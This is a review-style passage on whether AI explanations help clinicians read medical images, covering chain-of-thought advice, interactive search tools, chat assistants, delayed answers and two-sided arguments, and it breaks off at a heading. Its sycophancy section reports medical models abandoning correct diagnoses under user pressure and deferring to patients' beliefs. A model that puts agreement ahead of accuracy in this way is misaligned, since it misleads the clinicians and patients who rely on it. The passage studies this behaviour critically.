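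An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, if the woman had a collapsed lung, the diagnosis would be wrong, but the description of her haze could still be accurate.

Explanations helped in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where their quality matched that of the advice. In these cases, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only a heat map. In the "confusing" and "misleading" cases, heat maps made participants 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation did. Text was especially risky in the "misleading" cases, where it made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

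A well-written explanation is therefore useful only if the AI explains its correct answers better than its mistakes. If a model explained both equally well, there would be no "revealing" cases, and clinicians would lose a warning sign.

### The 101 radiologists

The most encouraging result for step-by-step reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists wrote diagnoses in their own words for the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a standard output (a diagnosis with little or no reasoning), a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a chain-of-thought explanation.

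Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The other two groups did not do significantly better than the group without AI.

| | Standard output | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first item) | 80% |
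| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Adherence when diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Adherence when only the diagnosis was right | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Adherence when only the explanation was right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Adherence when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's mistakes. That is plausible in comparison with the list, but the table doesn't support it in comparison with the standard output. With either format, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, and about 90% of the time when both were right.

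Part of the 7.2-point gain comes from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with chain of thought and 15 with the standard output, and each case is worth 5 points. Radiologists gave the right diagnosis about 90% of the time when the advice was right. They followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, so they could have been right in at most about 70% of those cases. One more correct piece of advice would therefore add roughly 1 to 4.5 points.

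The rest may come from cases in which GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons. In those cases, radiologists followed its advice 94% of the time with chain of thought and 81% with the standard output. This made them more accurate, but if they were checking the steps, a faulty one should have made them less willing to agree. Differences between the groups could also explain some of the gain, as only 23 radiologists saw chain of thought and 24 saw the standard output.

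In one of two attempts to remove the effect of better advice, Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard output, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. The percentages imply that only eight cases were left. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 had probably got all eight right, so this comparison can't show whether any format helps radiologists catch mistakes.

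Second, they used all the cases in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the standard output (p = 0.016). This is the best evidence that the format itself helped, but the regression treats all correct advice alike, even though correct advice is worth more on a hard case. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the standard output was no longer significant (p = 0.081).

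The published example also raises doubts about what "chain of thought" meant here. GPT-4's answer begins with the diagnosis and then lists the reasons, so the reasons could not have led to it. The reasons mostly repeat the written case description, which already mentioned the mass in the patient's eye socket and the tumours in the liver. The radiologists could check whether these facts fitted the diagnosis, but the explanation did little to help them interpret the scans.

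All groups of radiologists were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. The groups rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, although their results differed.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors routinely use a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, to avoid settling on the first idea that comes to mind. Radiologists who saw such a list from GPT-4 still followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong.

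The published example shows how a list of possible diagnoses can mislead. The patient had been blind in one eye for years and now had a mass in that eye and tumours elsewhere in her body. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye. The standard output and the chain-of-thought explanation both suggested melanoma, but the list had metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other conditions, none of them melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop looking for other possibilities because a list of five looks complete.

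That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, its second was right. Perhaps the ranking was persuasive. The list in the example isn't balanced, since it gives reasons against the lower-ranked diagnoses but none against the first.

The comparison with the other formats is also slightly unfair, because the list's first item was wrong in seven cases, the standard output in five and the chain-of-thought answer in four. The additional mistakes may have been harder to recognise, but a difference between 80% and 30% is too large to dismiss easily.

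Spitzer and colleagues think lists might suit more accurate models, but better accuracy alone wouldn't give lists an advantage. Although such a model would make fewer mistakes for radiologists to accept, the radiologists also followed correct advice slightly less often with lists than with chain of thought.

### When better reasoning makes mistakes more convincing

A study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, looked directly at the quality of rationales. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. (The article credits the descriptions with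 the improvement, but the model changed too.)

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but also more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). Suppose readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. Those odds ratios would change the figures to about 16% and 42%. Better rationales would then do more good than harm only if the model was right more than about 78% of the time, and neither arrangement was that accurate.

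In one case, a lump in a woman's chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale described the position of the lump and the way it took up contrast dye, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first misdiagnosed a man with a fungal lung infection. After reading the model's correct and well-argued answer, all five gave the correct diagnosis.

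More expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). In the same invented example, this would reduce acceptance from 30% to about 19%. Experts may do better because they know the alternatives that a one-sided rationale leaves out. This difference is a problem for hospitals that hope to use AI where specialists are scarce.

The researchers didn't randomize the quality of the rationales. A wrong diagnosis that fits the image well is easier to argue for, and readers would also be more likely to accept it without any argument. Some of the effect of better rationales may therefore come from the cases themselves. But the pattern matches the result for the "misleading" combination in the study of 85 clinicians, where the researchers could compare text explanations with no explanation at all.

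### Older models and newer ones

The models in these experiments are well behind the best available in December 2026. Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and GPT-5 is from 2025. Kayser and colleagues built their own small model and deliberately tested it with many errors. The editing tests used small medical models, which aren't a reliable guide to how the largest current models reason.

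The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but clinicians' reactions to a persuasive paragraph may change more slowly. If a model is right 80% of the time and clinicians accept 30% of its mistakes, they accept six wrong answers per 100 cases. If a newer model is right 97% of the time but defends its mistakes so persuasively that clinicians accept 80% of them, they accept 2.4. Patients would be safer with the newer model, even though clinicians would catch fewer than one of its mistakes per 100 cases.

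## Does it help to let the clinician question or steer the AI?

A doctor who doubts one sentence of a written rationale usually has a follow-up question. If the AI wrote that the woman's lung had kept its volume, the doctor might ask whether the AI would still favour pneumonia if the lung had shrunk. Interactive explanations let clinicians pursue such questions, but "interactive" can mean anything from switching off a heat map to holding a conversation.

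### What the software recomputes

The table shows four kinds of interaction, applied to the woman's radiograph.

| What the doctor does | What the software does | What the doctor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the warm patch on or off | Redraws the screen | Nothing new about the AI, although the haze is easier to see without the patch |
| Clicks on the haze to get a score | Looks up or computes a score for that spot | The AI's score for the haze, separate from the rest of the image |
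| Searches again using only the diaphragm, or corrects the score for lost volume | Runs the search, or the last stage of the model, again | Which past cases have a similar diaphragm, or how much the diagnosis depends on lost volume |
| Asks "Could this be a collapsed lung?" | Writes a reply, sometimes after running another analysis | It depends on what the reply is based on |

Switching off a heat map adds no evidence about the model, so any benefit must come from a clearer view of the image or better timing. If the doctor picks a spot and sees its score, that score is new to them even if the software computed it in advance, and it concerns the place they were worried about. Correcting a feature in a concept bottleneck model produces a new prediction. Refining a search shows what the search program treats as similar, but it gives no information about a separate classifier that produced the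 0.82 output.

Dialogue is harder to classify. A chat program could cover the diaphragm in the image, rerun the classifier and report the new score, which would be real evidence. It could also write a plausible reply without running anything, and the doctor might not be able to tell the difference.

### Scores on request for mammograms

Traditional computer-aided detection software marks every suspicious spot on a mammogram. An interactive version hides each mark and its score until the reader clicks on that location. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint mass can check its score without having to dismiss the software's false marks elsewhere.

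*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) reports that this helped readers find masses. Their average sensitivity at false-alarm rates below 10% rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it. Reading a case took about a second longer with the software (85.9 seconds against 84.7), a difference that could be due to chance.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared clicking for a score with the traditional marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, once with each version. Eighty came from patients with a cancer, including 17 that screening had missed. Readers located 57% of the cancers without help and 62% when they could click for a score, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 20%. With the traditional marks, they located the same share as without help.

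The result for clicking differed significantly from unaided reading (p = 0.009), but that doesn't establish that clicking is better than traditional marks. The timing also differed, because readers recorded their findings before the traditional marks appeared but could click as they read in the other sessions.

The readers' main difficulty was probably in judging masses they had already seen. A reader can't click on a mass they haven't noticed, so if they had mainly been overlooking cancers, the marks should have helped more. Clicking also does little to prevent errors of omission, because the software's mark on an unsuspected cancer stays hidden.

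Both experiments predate the deep networks in current products. If newer software raises fewer false alarms, there is less reason to hide its marks. The overall scores also don't show what readers did when the software gave a harmless spot a high score.

### Steering an image search

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, let pathologists steer a search for similar images. Their program at Google, SMILY, finds past tissue samples that resemble a new one. Three pathologists who helped design it over several months explained that no single measure of similarity would be enough, because they might care about inflammation at one moment and want the search to ignore it the next.

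SMILY therefore has three tools for refining a search:

- Refine by region: the user crops the image, and the crop becomes the new query. The ward doctor could search with the diaphragm alone.
- Refine by example: the user picks useful results, and the program averages their vectors and searches with the average.
- Refine by concept: the user moves a slider to get more or less of a named feature.

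The sliders use concept activation vectors, the same directions that TCAV uses to test a network for a concept. If $q$ is the vector of the query image, $v_C$ the vector for the concept and $s$ the slider setting, the program searches with

$$q' = q + s\,v_C$$

Suppose the woman's radiograph has the vector (4, 1) and the concept vector for lost lung volume is (0, 2). Setting the slider to 0.5 changes the query to (4, 2), and the program returns cases that resemble hers but show more loss of volume. Labelling a new concept takes little work, because vectors learned from 20 labelled images were already very close to those learned from the full set.

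The tools changed the results as intended. Pathologists who didn't know which results had been refined used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly the desired feature was present. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders, from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping and from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples. Sliders worked less well for reducing a feature. A user who asked for fewer fused glands sometimes got tissue with no glands.

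Twelve other pathologists then used SMILY for three prostate images and a plain ranked list of similar images for three more. Pathologists had previously disagreed about all six diagnoses. The participants rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and reported less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They also rated SMILY as more capable, and all 12 preferred it.

Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, nor was their confidence higher. With 36 readings per interface, the study could have detected only a large difference. As with other formats, the ratings improved, but there was no evidence that the decisions did.

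### Was it the program's error or the pathologist's?

The pathologists also used the tools to investigate the search program. When it returned unexpected images, they couldn't tell whether the results were wrong or reflected something they had missed. One pathologist kept getting examples of a precancerous condition and began to doubt their own reading. To check the results, pathologists cropped out whatever they thought was skewing them and searched again.

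The ward doctor could do the same if a search with the woman's radiograph returned mostly images of collapsed lungs. If these disappear from the results when the doctor crops out a monitoring lead, the lead probably caused the match. If they remain when the doctor crops the image to the lower right lung, something in that area is causing the match, and the doctor has good reason to look at it again.

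But this test shows which part of the image caused the match, not whether that part matters medically. If the doctor suspects that the diaphragm is misleading the program and crops it out, the matches with collapsed lungs may disappear even though the program was right.

Refining a search can also reinforce a mistake. Some pathologists were reassured when each round returned more cases with the diagnosis they had in mind. With refine by example, this reassurance is partly circular, because the program drops the original image from the query. If the ward doctor picks two radiographs of pneumonia, the next results will resemble those two, regardless of what the woman's lung looks like.

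One pathologist worried that moving a slider meant feeding in their own interpretation and hoping to get it back. Cai and colleagues found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, but warned of confirmation bias and suggested that the software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried.

SMILY is now an old system, built on a general-purpose image network. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes three interactive tools from 2025, though they assist with classification more than with image search. One is for identifying cancer subtypes from cell samples. MEDebiaser uses human feedback to reduce bias in image classifiers. ItpCtrl-AI models radiologists' intentions so that radiologists can control the system, and it is one of only four systems in the review that researchers evaluated in a prospective clinical setting.

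### Interactive features on prostate MRI

The review's main example of a successful interactive explanation comes from *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, by Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues. They used scans of 1,224 men to develop an AI that detects suspicious spots in the prostate and classifies them as cancer or benign. It explains each classification with features from PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for how suspicious a spot looks. A custom interface shows these features with a colour map over the scan, according to AuntMinnie's *Explainable artificial intelligence elevates prostate MRI reads*.

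With the AI's help, non-expert readers' confidence in assessing spots with a PI-RADS score of 3, the uncertain middle category, rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5. They also read 58 seconds faster. Ud Din and colleagues report that there were seven radiologists and that their PI-RADS scores became more accurate, but Hamm and colleagues do not mention this gain in their abstract. The improvements in confidence and speed are therefore better supported than the improvement in accuracy.

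Only 80% of the AI's 1,352 explanations were accurate, so the average rise in confidence could include cases where the explanation was wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues contrast Hamm and colleagues' study with the two by Gulum and colleagues, in which heat maps didn't help radiologists with prostate MRI. They conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That may be true, but the studies also used different AI models and designs. And because Hamm and colleagues' readers had both named features and interaction, the comparison can't show which made the difference.

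### Suggestions that residents could dismiss

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of interaction. Ophthalmology residents examined cross-sectional scans of the retina for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels leak fluid and damage central vision. The software gave them a heat map that they could switch on and off with a right-click, and a draft list of findings that they could edit. Li and colleagues had trained the heat map to match where retina specialists looked.

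Ten residents used the heat map alone and four used the draft alone. In the main experiment, eight residents used both. They read 15 eyes without help, 15 with help and 15 without help again.

| | Before | With both kinds of help | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 83.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Correct diagnoses per minute | 3.40 | 4.76 | 4.02 |
| Seconds per eye | 26.0 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Seconds before the final diagnosis | 10.8 | 13.3 | 7.4 |
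| Seconds spent editing comments | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the 40% rise in correct diagnoses per minute. Some of it probably comes from practice, because the residents were still faster than at the start after the help was gone. If practice had raised the rate steadily from 3.40 to 4.02, they would have reached about 3.7 in the middle block without help, and the gain would be nearer 28%. (The residents may instead have learned from the software where to look, but the fixed order makes the two explanations hard to separate.)

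The residents did not reach a diagnosis faster with the software. The time they saved came from editing comments, so the experiment is better evidence for a prefilled draft than for a heat map that clinicians can dismiss. It also had no comparison group with a heat map that stayed on.

The residents' behaviour and comments are more informative about the design. They tended to look at the plain scan first and check the heat map afterwards, and one wrote that their "first instinct was to click off the overlay". They found the coloured areas too extensive and wanted two or three precise spots, or a way to show only one type of finding, such as fluid. Three of the four residents most wanted a confidence score for each suggestion, and three wanted to click on a finding in the text and see the matching place on the scan.

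Li and colleagues had not built these features, so the requests are preferences from a very small group. The confidence scores have some independent support. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest radiograph experiment, the network's confidence separated true findings from false alarms better than its heat maps did. A score for each finding would help in the same way only if findings with high scores were more often correct.

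Residents could edit the draft, but they did not always catch its mistakes. In the main experiment, they kept 85.5% of the suggested findings, but that figure doesn't show how many of the findings were right. In the experiment with the draft alone, the software sometimes added "hemorrhage", which was not on its list of approved terms and which Li and colleagues considered high-risk. Residents deleted it 71% of the time.

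### Explanations in conversation

The most detailed experiment on conversational explanation comes from outside medicine. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, once before and once after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. A second could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including the most important factors and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third got the same five kinds by choosing questions from buttons in a scripted chat. A fourth could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

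| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation made participants significantly worse at resisting wrong advice, and the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. Most of the harm also appeared with the dashboard, so conversation can't be the only cause. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group would have done better by copying the AI.

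A fifth group used a scripted chat that pointed them to the factors behind their own first answer, to get them to compare their reasoning with the AI's. The chat didn't significantly improve their reliance on the AI.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Participants who used the GPT-4 chat were worst at identifying the factors that influenced the AI's output, although the chat would answer any question they asked. He and colleagues also write in their abstract that the scripted chat improved understanding more than the dashboard did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

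Most participants had no background in machine learning, and each saw only about three wrong recommendations. A radiologist can check a claim against the image better than a layperson can judge a loan. But the GPT-4 chat used real explanation methods, so its replies were better grounded than a chatbot's unsupported account of a radiograph would be.

### Clinicians using a chat assistant

Most tests with people reading medical images cover help with diagnosis, not questions about an image model's prediction. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, readers looked up possible diagnoses with either a language-model search assistant or an ordinary internet search. The results suggest that the assistant could make readers more accurate, but it had no clear effect on their speed or confidence.

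The assistant cited an average of 13 web sources per case, too many for a reader to check each one, and 5.4% of its responses still contained false information. The paper contrasts its results with those of Siepmann and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 with more experienced readers and found higher confidence but no significant gain in accuracy.

A chat assistant's replies may also depend little on the image, since some of the models tested in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* ignored the radiograph. Such a model's answer to the ward doctor's follow-up question about the diaphragm would provide no further evidence.

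### Asking until the AI agrees

Conversation carries a further risk called sycophancy, which *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) defines as putting agreement with the user ahead of factual correctness. The paper attributes it to training that rewards responses people approve of. According to research summarised in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), user pressure can override a medical model's reading of an image, and many models change their answers at the first objections.

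*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured how often models changed their leading diagnosis in conversations with simulated patients. They did so in 42.7% of conversations, switching to the patient's own belief in 23.2% and to a third diagnosis in 19.5%. A patient who simply disagreed changed the diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed an alternative. Larger models and those with medical training still changed their diagnoses, but less often.

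Some of these changes may have been reasonable, and the experiment didn't involve clinicians reading images. But changes like these could still mislead a doctor. Suppose a model switches to the doctor's diagnosis after 20% of challenges, whatever the radiograph shows. A doctor willing to challenge it up to five times would get agreement 67% of the time, even when the doctor is wrong.

The order of the conversation may matter. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* describes text-only experiments by Ping and colleagues in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when included with the question, but less so when introduced after the model had answered. The ward doctor might therefore learn more by asking what the radiograph shows before mentioning a collapsed lung.

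Other kinds of interaction are less exposed to this problem. For example, if the software computes a score before the doctor clicks, clicking doesn't change it. But a doctor can still try different spots until a high score appears, or move a slider until the search returns the expected disease.

### Time, and the missing comparison

The time interaction takes varies greatly. Clicking for a score on a mammogram added about a second per case. With SMILY, a typical slider adjustment took 15 seconds, while a round of refining by example took 86. SMILY users still reported less effort than with the plain list, because the list required them to page through irrelevant images.

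Very few studies compare an interactive format with the same content shown statically. Among these experiments with clinicians, only the 2013 one by Hupse et al. comes close. In a separate study with laypeople, He et al. offered the same five kinds of explanation on a dashboard and in a scripted chat, and found no significant difference in reliance. But the dashboard was also interactive, since participants chose what to open.

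The other experiments changed what users saw as well as whether they could interact with the AI. SMILY's users saw different images once they refined a search, and Li and colleagues compared their software with no help at all, so a static display might have worked just as well. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, a language model's list of three possible diagnoses included the right one for 85.0% of brain tumours, compared with 62.5% for trainees' own lists, although the model also received a written report that the trainees didn't have. Trainees could use such a list without questioning the model. The four pathologists who used PathSearch couldn't refine its results, but they still became much more accurate.

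## Does it help to delay the AI's answer or argue both sides?

An explanation can appear before or after the doctor forms an opinion, and it can support one diagnosis or several. If the ward doctor reads "pneumonia, 0.82" before looking at the woman's lungs, the doctor will probably look for signs of pneumonia, find the haze and perhaps never check the diaphragm. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information received. A doctor who had already written "collapsed lung, because the diaphragm is raised" would have a reason to question the same score and heat map.

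Some designs make the clinician answer before seeing the AI's answer. Others show the evidence for and against each diagnosis, or present two opposed explanations, and leave the verdict to the clinician.

### Making people think first

Designs that make people think before they accept advice are known as cognitive forcing. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list four:

- update: the person answers, sees the AI's answer and can then change their own;
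- wait: the AI's answer appears only after 30 seconds;
- on demand: the AI's answer appears only if the person asks for it;
- explanation only: the person sees the AI's explanation but not its answer.

In the best-known experiments, which Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021, members of the public did a task that needed no specialist knowledge. Miller (2023) reports in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that cognitive forcing made participants slightly better at rejecting wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve their overall performance. The benefit may have been too small to detect in overall performance, or participants may also have rejected more of the correct recommendations.

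Participants liked these designs least, although they were the ones that reduced over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to exert mental effort. In a hospital, a doctor who resents the extra step could type any answer just to see the AI's.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In the loan experiment, everyone answered first, but participants who saw explanations gave up most of their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

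### The dermatology study of August 2026

A study published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 varied when clinicians saw the AI's help and what form it took. According to its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians each viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

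The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four formats. All four showed the AI's prediction and confidence, and three also included either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images that shared the predicted diagnosis, or a text explanation by GPT-4V. The researchers also randomized when physicians saw the AI's output. In half of the designs, physicians answered alone, saw the output and answered again. In the other half, they first answered with the output on the screen and then reconsidered with it hidden.

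Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone raised it by 25.8 points and text explanations by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four. These results are the basis for Zewe's report that clinicians did best with only a prediction. But the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so the study gives only weak evidence that the explanations lowered accuracy compared with the prediction alone, and no evidence that they raised it.

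One advantage of text explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for physicians who saw text explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, even if they often replace their own wrong answers with the AI's.

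The physicians also underused correct advice. Even with the AI's help, their first choice was right only about a third of the time, far less often than the AI's. The share who included the right diagnosis among their three answers rose much more, from 16% to about 60%. Many seem to have ranked the AI's suggestion below their own.

In a separate experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether moles were melanomas before and after seeing the output of an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

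| Format | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. If these figures held for other AIs, text would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though text made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

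### Did the order matter?

For both physicians and laypeople, final accuracy was about the same in either order. The evidence that order matters comes from the share of participants who were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as having all their correct answers on cases the AI also got right. Among physicians, this share was 19 percentage points higher when text explanations came first than when physicians answered first.

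*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to AI errors. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Among laypeople, seeing the AI first raised the share by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

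The measure also doesn't reliably identify deference. A physician who would have missed the two or three cases the AI got wrong anyway counts as deferential, even if they ignored the AI completely. This could partly explain why physicians labeled deferential were less accurate at the start, and why more of the 320 medical students who did the same task got that label.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The risk of anchoring on the AI's diagnosis is a good reason to try this, but their results don't show that committing first makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

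### Evidence without a verdict

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only postpones the AI's recommendation, and that the explanation still defends a single answer. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against whatever the person is considering and usually makes no recommendation. For the woman's radiograph, it would work like this:

1. The software rules out unlikely diagnoses and leaves a short list without ranking it, such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung.
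2. The doctor chooses one to examine.
3. The software shows which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it.
4. The doctor examines as many of the others as they like, then decides.

Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, which the software narrows to three. When the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).

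Part of the case for showing contrary evidence comes from Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents, which Miller cites. Residents who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept every option open did little better. The residents who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller concludes that asking doctors to stop using intuition would be a mistake, because experts' first ideas are often good.

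### Putting a number on the evidence

Le and colleagues calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how common a finding $e$ is among patients who have diagnosis $D$ with how common it is among patients who have any of the other diagnoses being considered:

$$W_D(e) = \log\left(\frac{\text{share of patients with } D \text{ who show } e}{\text{share of the other patients who show } e}\right)$$

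A positive value supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the woman has either pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and haze appears in 80% of patients with each condition. The weight of the haze is then log(0.8/0.8), which is zero. This display would show that the finding highlighted by the heat map does not help in choosing between the two diagnoses.

Suppose also that a raised diaphragm appears in 60% of collapsed lungs and 15% of pneumonias. Its weight in favour of collapse is log 4, or about 1.39. If 30% of patients with a collapsed lung and 60% of those with pneumonia have a cough, her cough has a weight of about −0.69. The two weights add up to about 0.69, which doubles the odds of a collapsed lung.

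Adding the weights like this assumes that the findings are independent for a given diagnosis. A raised diaphragm and crowded ribs both result from lost lung volume, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence for collapse. The doctor can also work out the AI's verdict from the totals, so hiding the verdict doesn't entirely prevent anchoring.

Le and colleagues tested the method with laypeople who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group made better decisions than the other two. It over-relied on the AI less than the first group did, but under-relied on it slightly more.

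They also paid more attention to the evidence on the screen than to their own knowledge. That may be sensible for laypeople pricing houses, but clinicians need their own knowledge to notice when the evidence is wrong. If the software misses the raised diaphragm, the evidence will be wrong for both pneumonia and collapse.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to images, with visual concepts as the evidence, and demonstrates it on skin cancer. Experiments are still needed to test whether it helps clinicians overrule the AI more often when it is wrong. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more effort than a simple recommendation, and suggests using it for important decisions when the person has time to explore the options.

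### Two opposed explanations

The "judicial" protocol is named after a court, where each side argues its case and a judge decides. Fregosi and Cabitza, in *A Frictional Design Approach*, describe it for a planned experiment on classifying hate speech. The participant first answers alone and rates their confidence. The screen then shows two arguments side by side, one for each answer, and the participant gives a final answer and a new confidence rating. Half of the participants see the arguments with their positions swapped, in case people favour the one on the left.

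Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tried the protocol with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists. The participants looked for fractures on 18 difficult spine X-rays, first on their own and then with two heat maps, one supporting each diagnosis. Experienced participants became more accurate on the complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence also rose. Less experienced participants benefited less, and the researchers suggest that comparing two maps may have overloaded them.

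The review by Ud Din and colleagues describes this experiment differently from the study's abstract. The review reports ten clinicians and a comparison with ordinary single predictions, while the abstract reports 16 clinicians and a comparison of answers before and after the maps. The review counts the experiment as evidence that explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI predictions, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that if the participants never saw a prediction.

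The other study that the review counts as positive for safety replaced the verdict with similar cases, and it has the same weakness. Neither result therefore shows that an explanation helped clinicians overrule an AI. The judicial result is also only just statistically significant and comes from a subgroup of a small sample. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the X-rays a second time.

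Heat maps for opposing diagnoses have a further problem when both diseases affect the same place. Grad-CAM can produce a map for "collapsed lung" as easily as one for "pneumonia" by starting the calculation from a different score, but on the woman's radiograph, both maps might highlight the haze. Two written arguments could distinguish the diagnoses better, since one could mention the haze and the other the raised diaphragm.

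Written arguments can mislead too. Fregosi and Cabitza warn that people may choose the more convincing argument even when it is wrong. If the woman has neither pneumonia nor a collapsed lung, a debate over those two diagnoses also makes it harder to think of the right one.

A fairer test compares the protocol with a single recommendation. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe one in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, using written cases with medical students and clinicians. In one version, a single system argues for two diagnoses, and in the other, two systems argue against each other. They were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025. Every participant works through five cases with a single recommendation before the judicial ones, so practice could affect the comparison.

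### Sleep specialists and a later check

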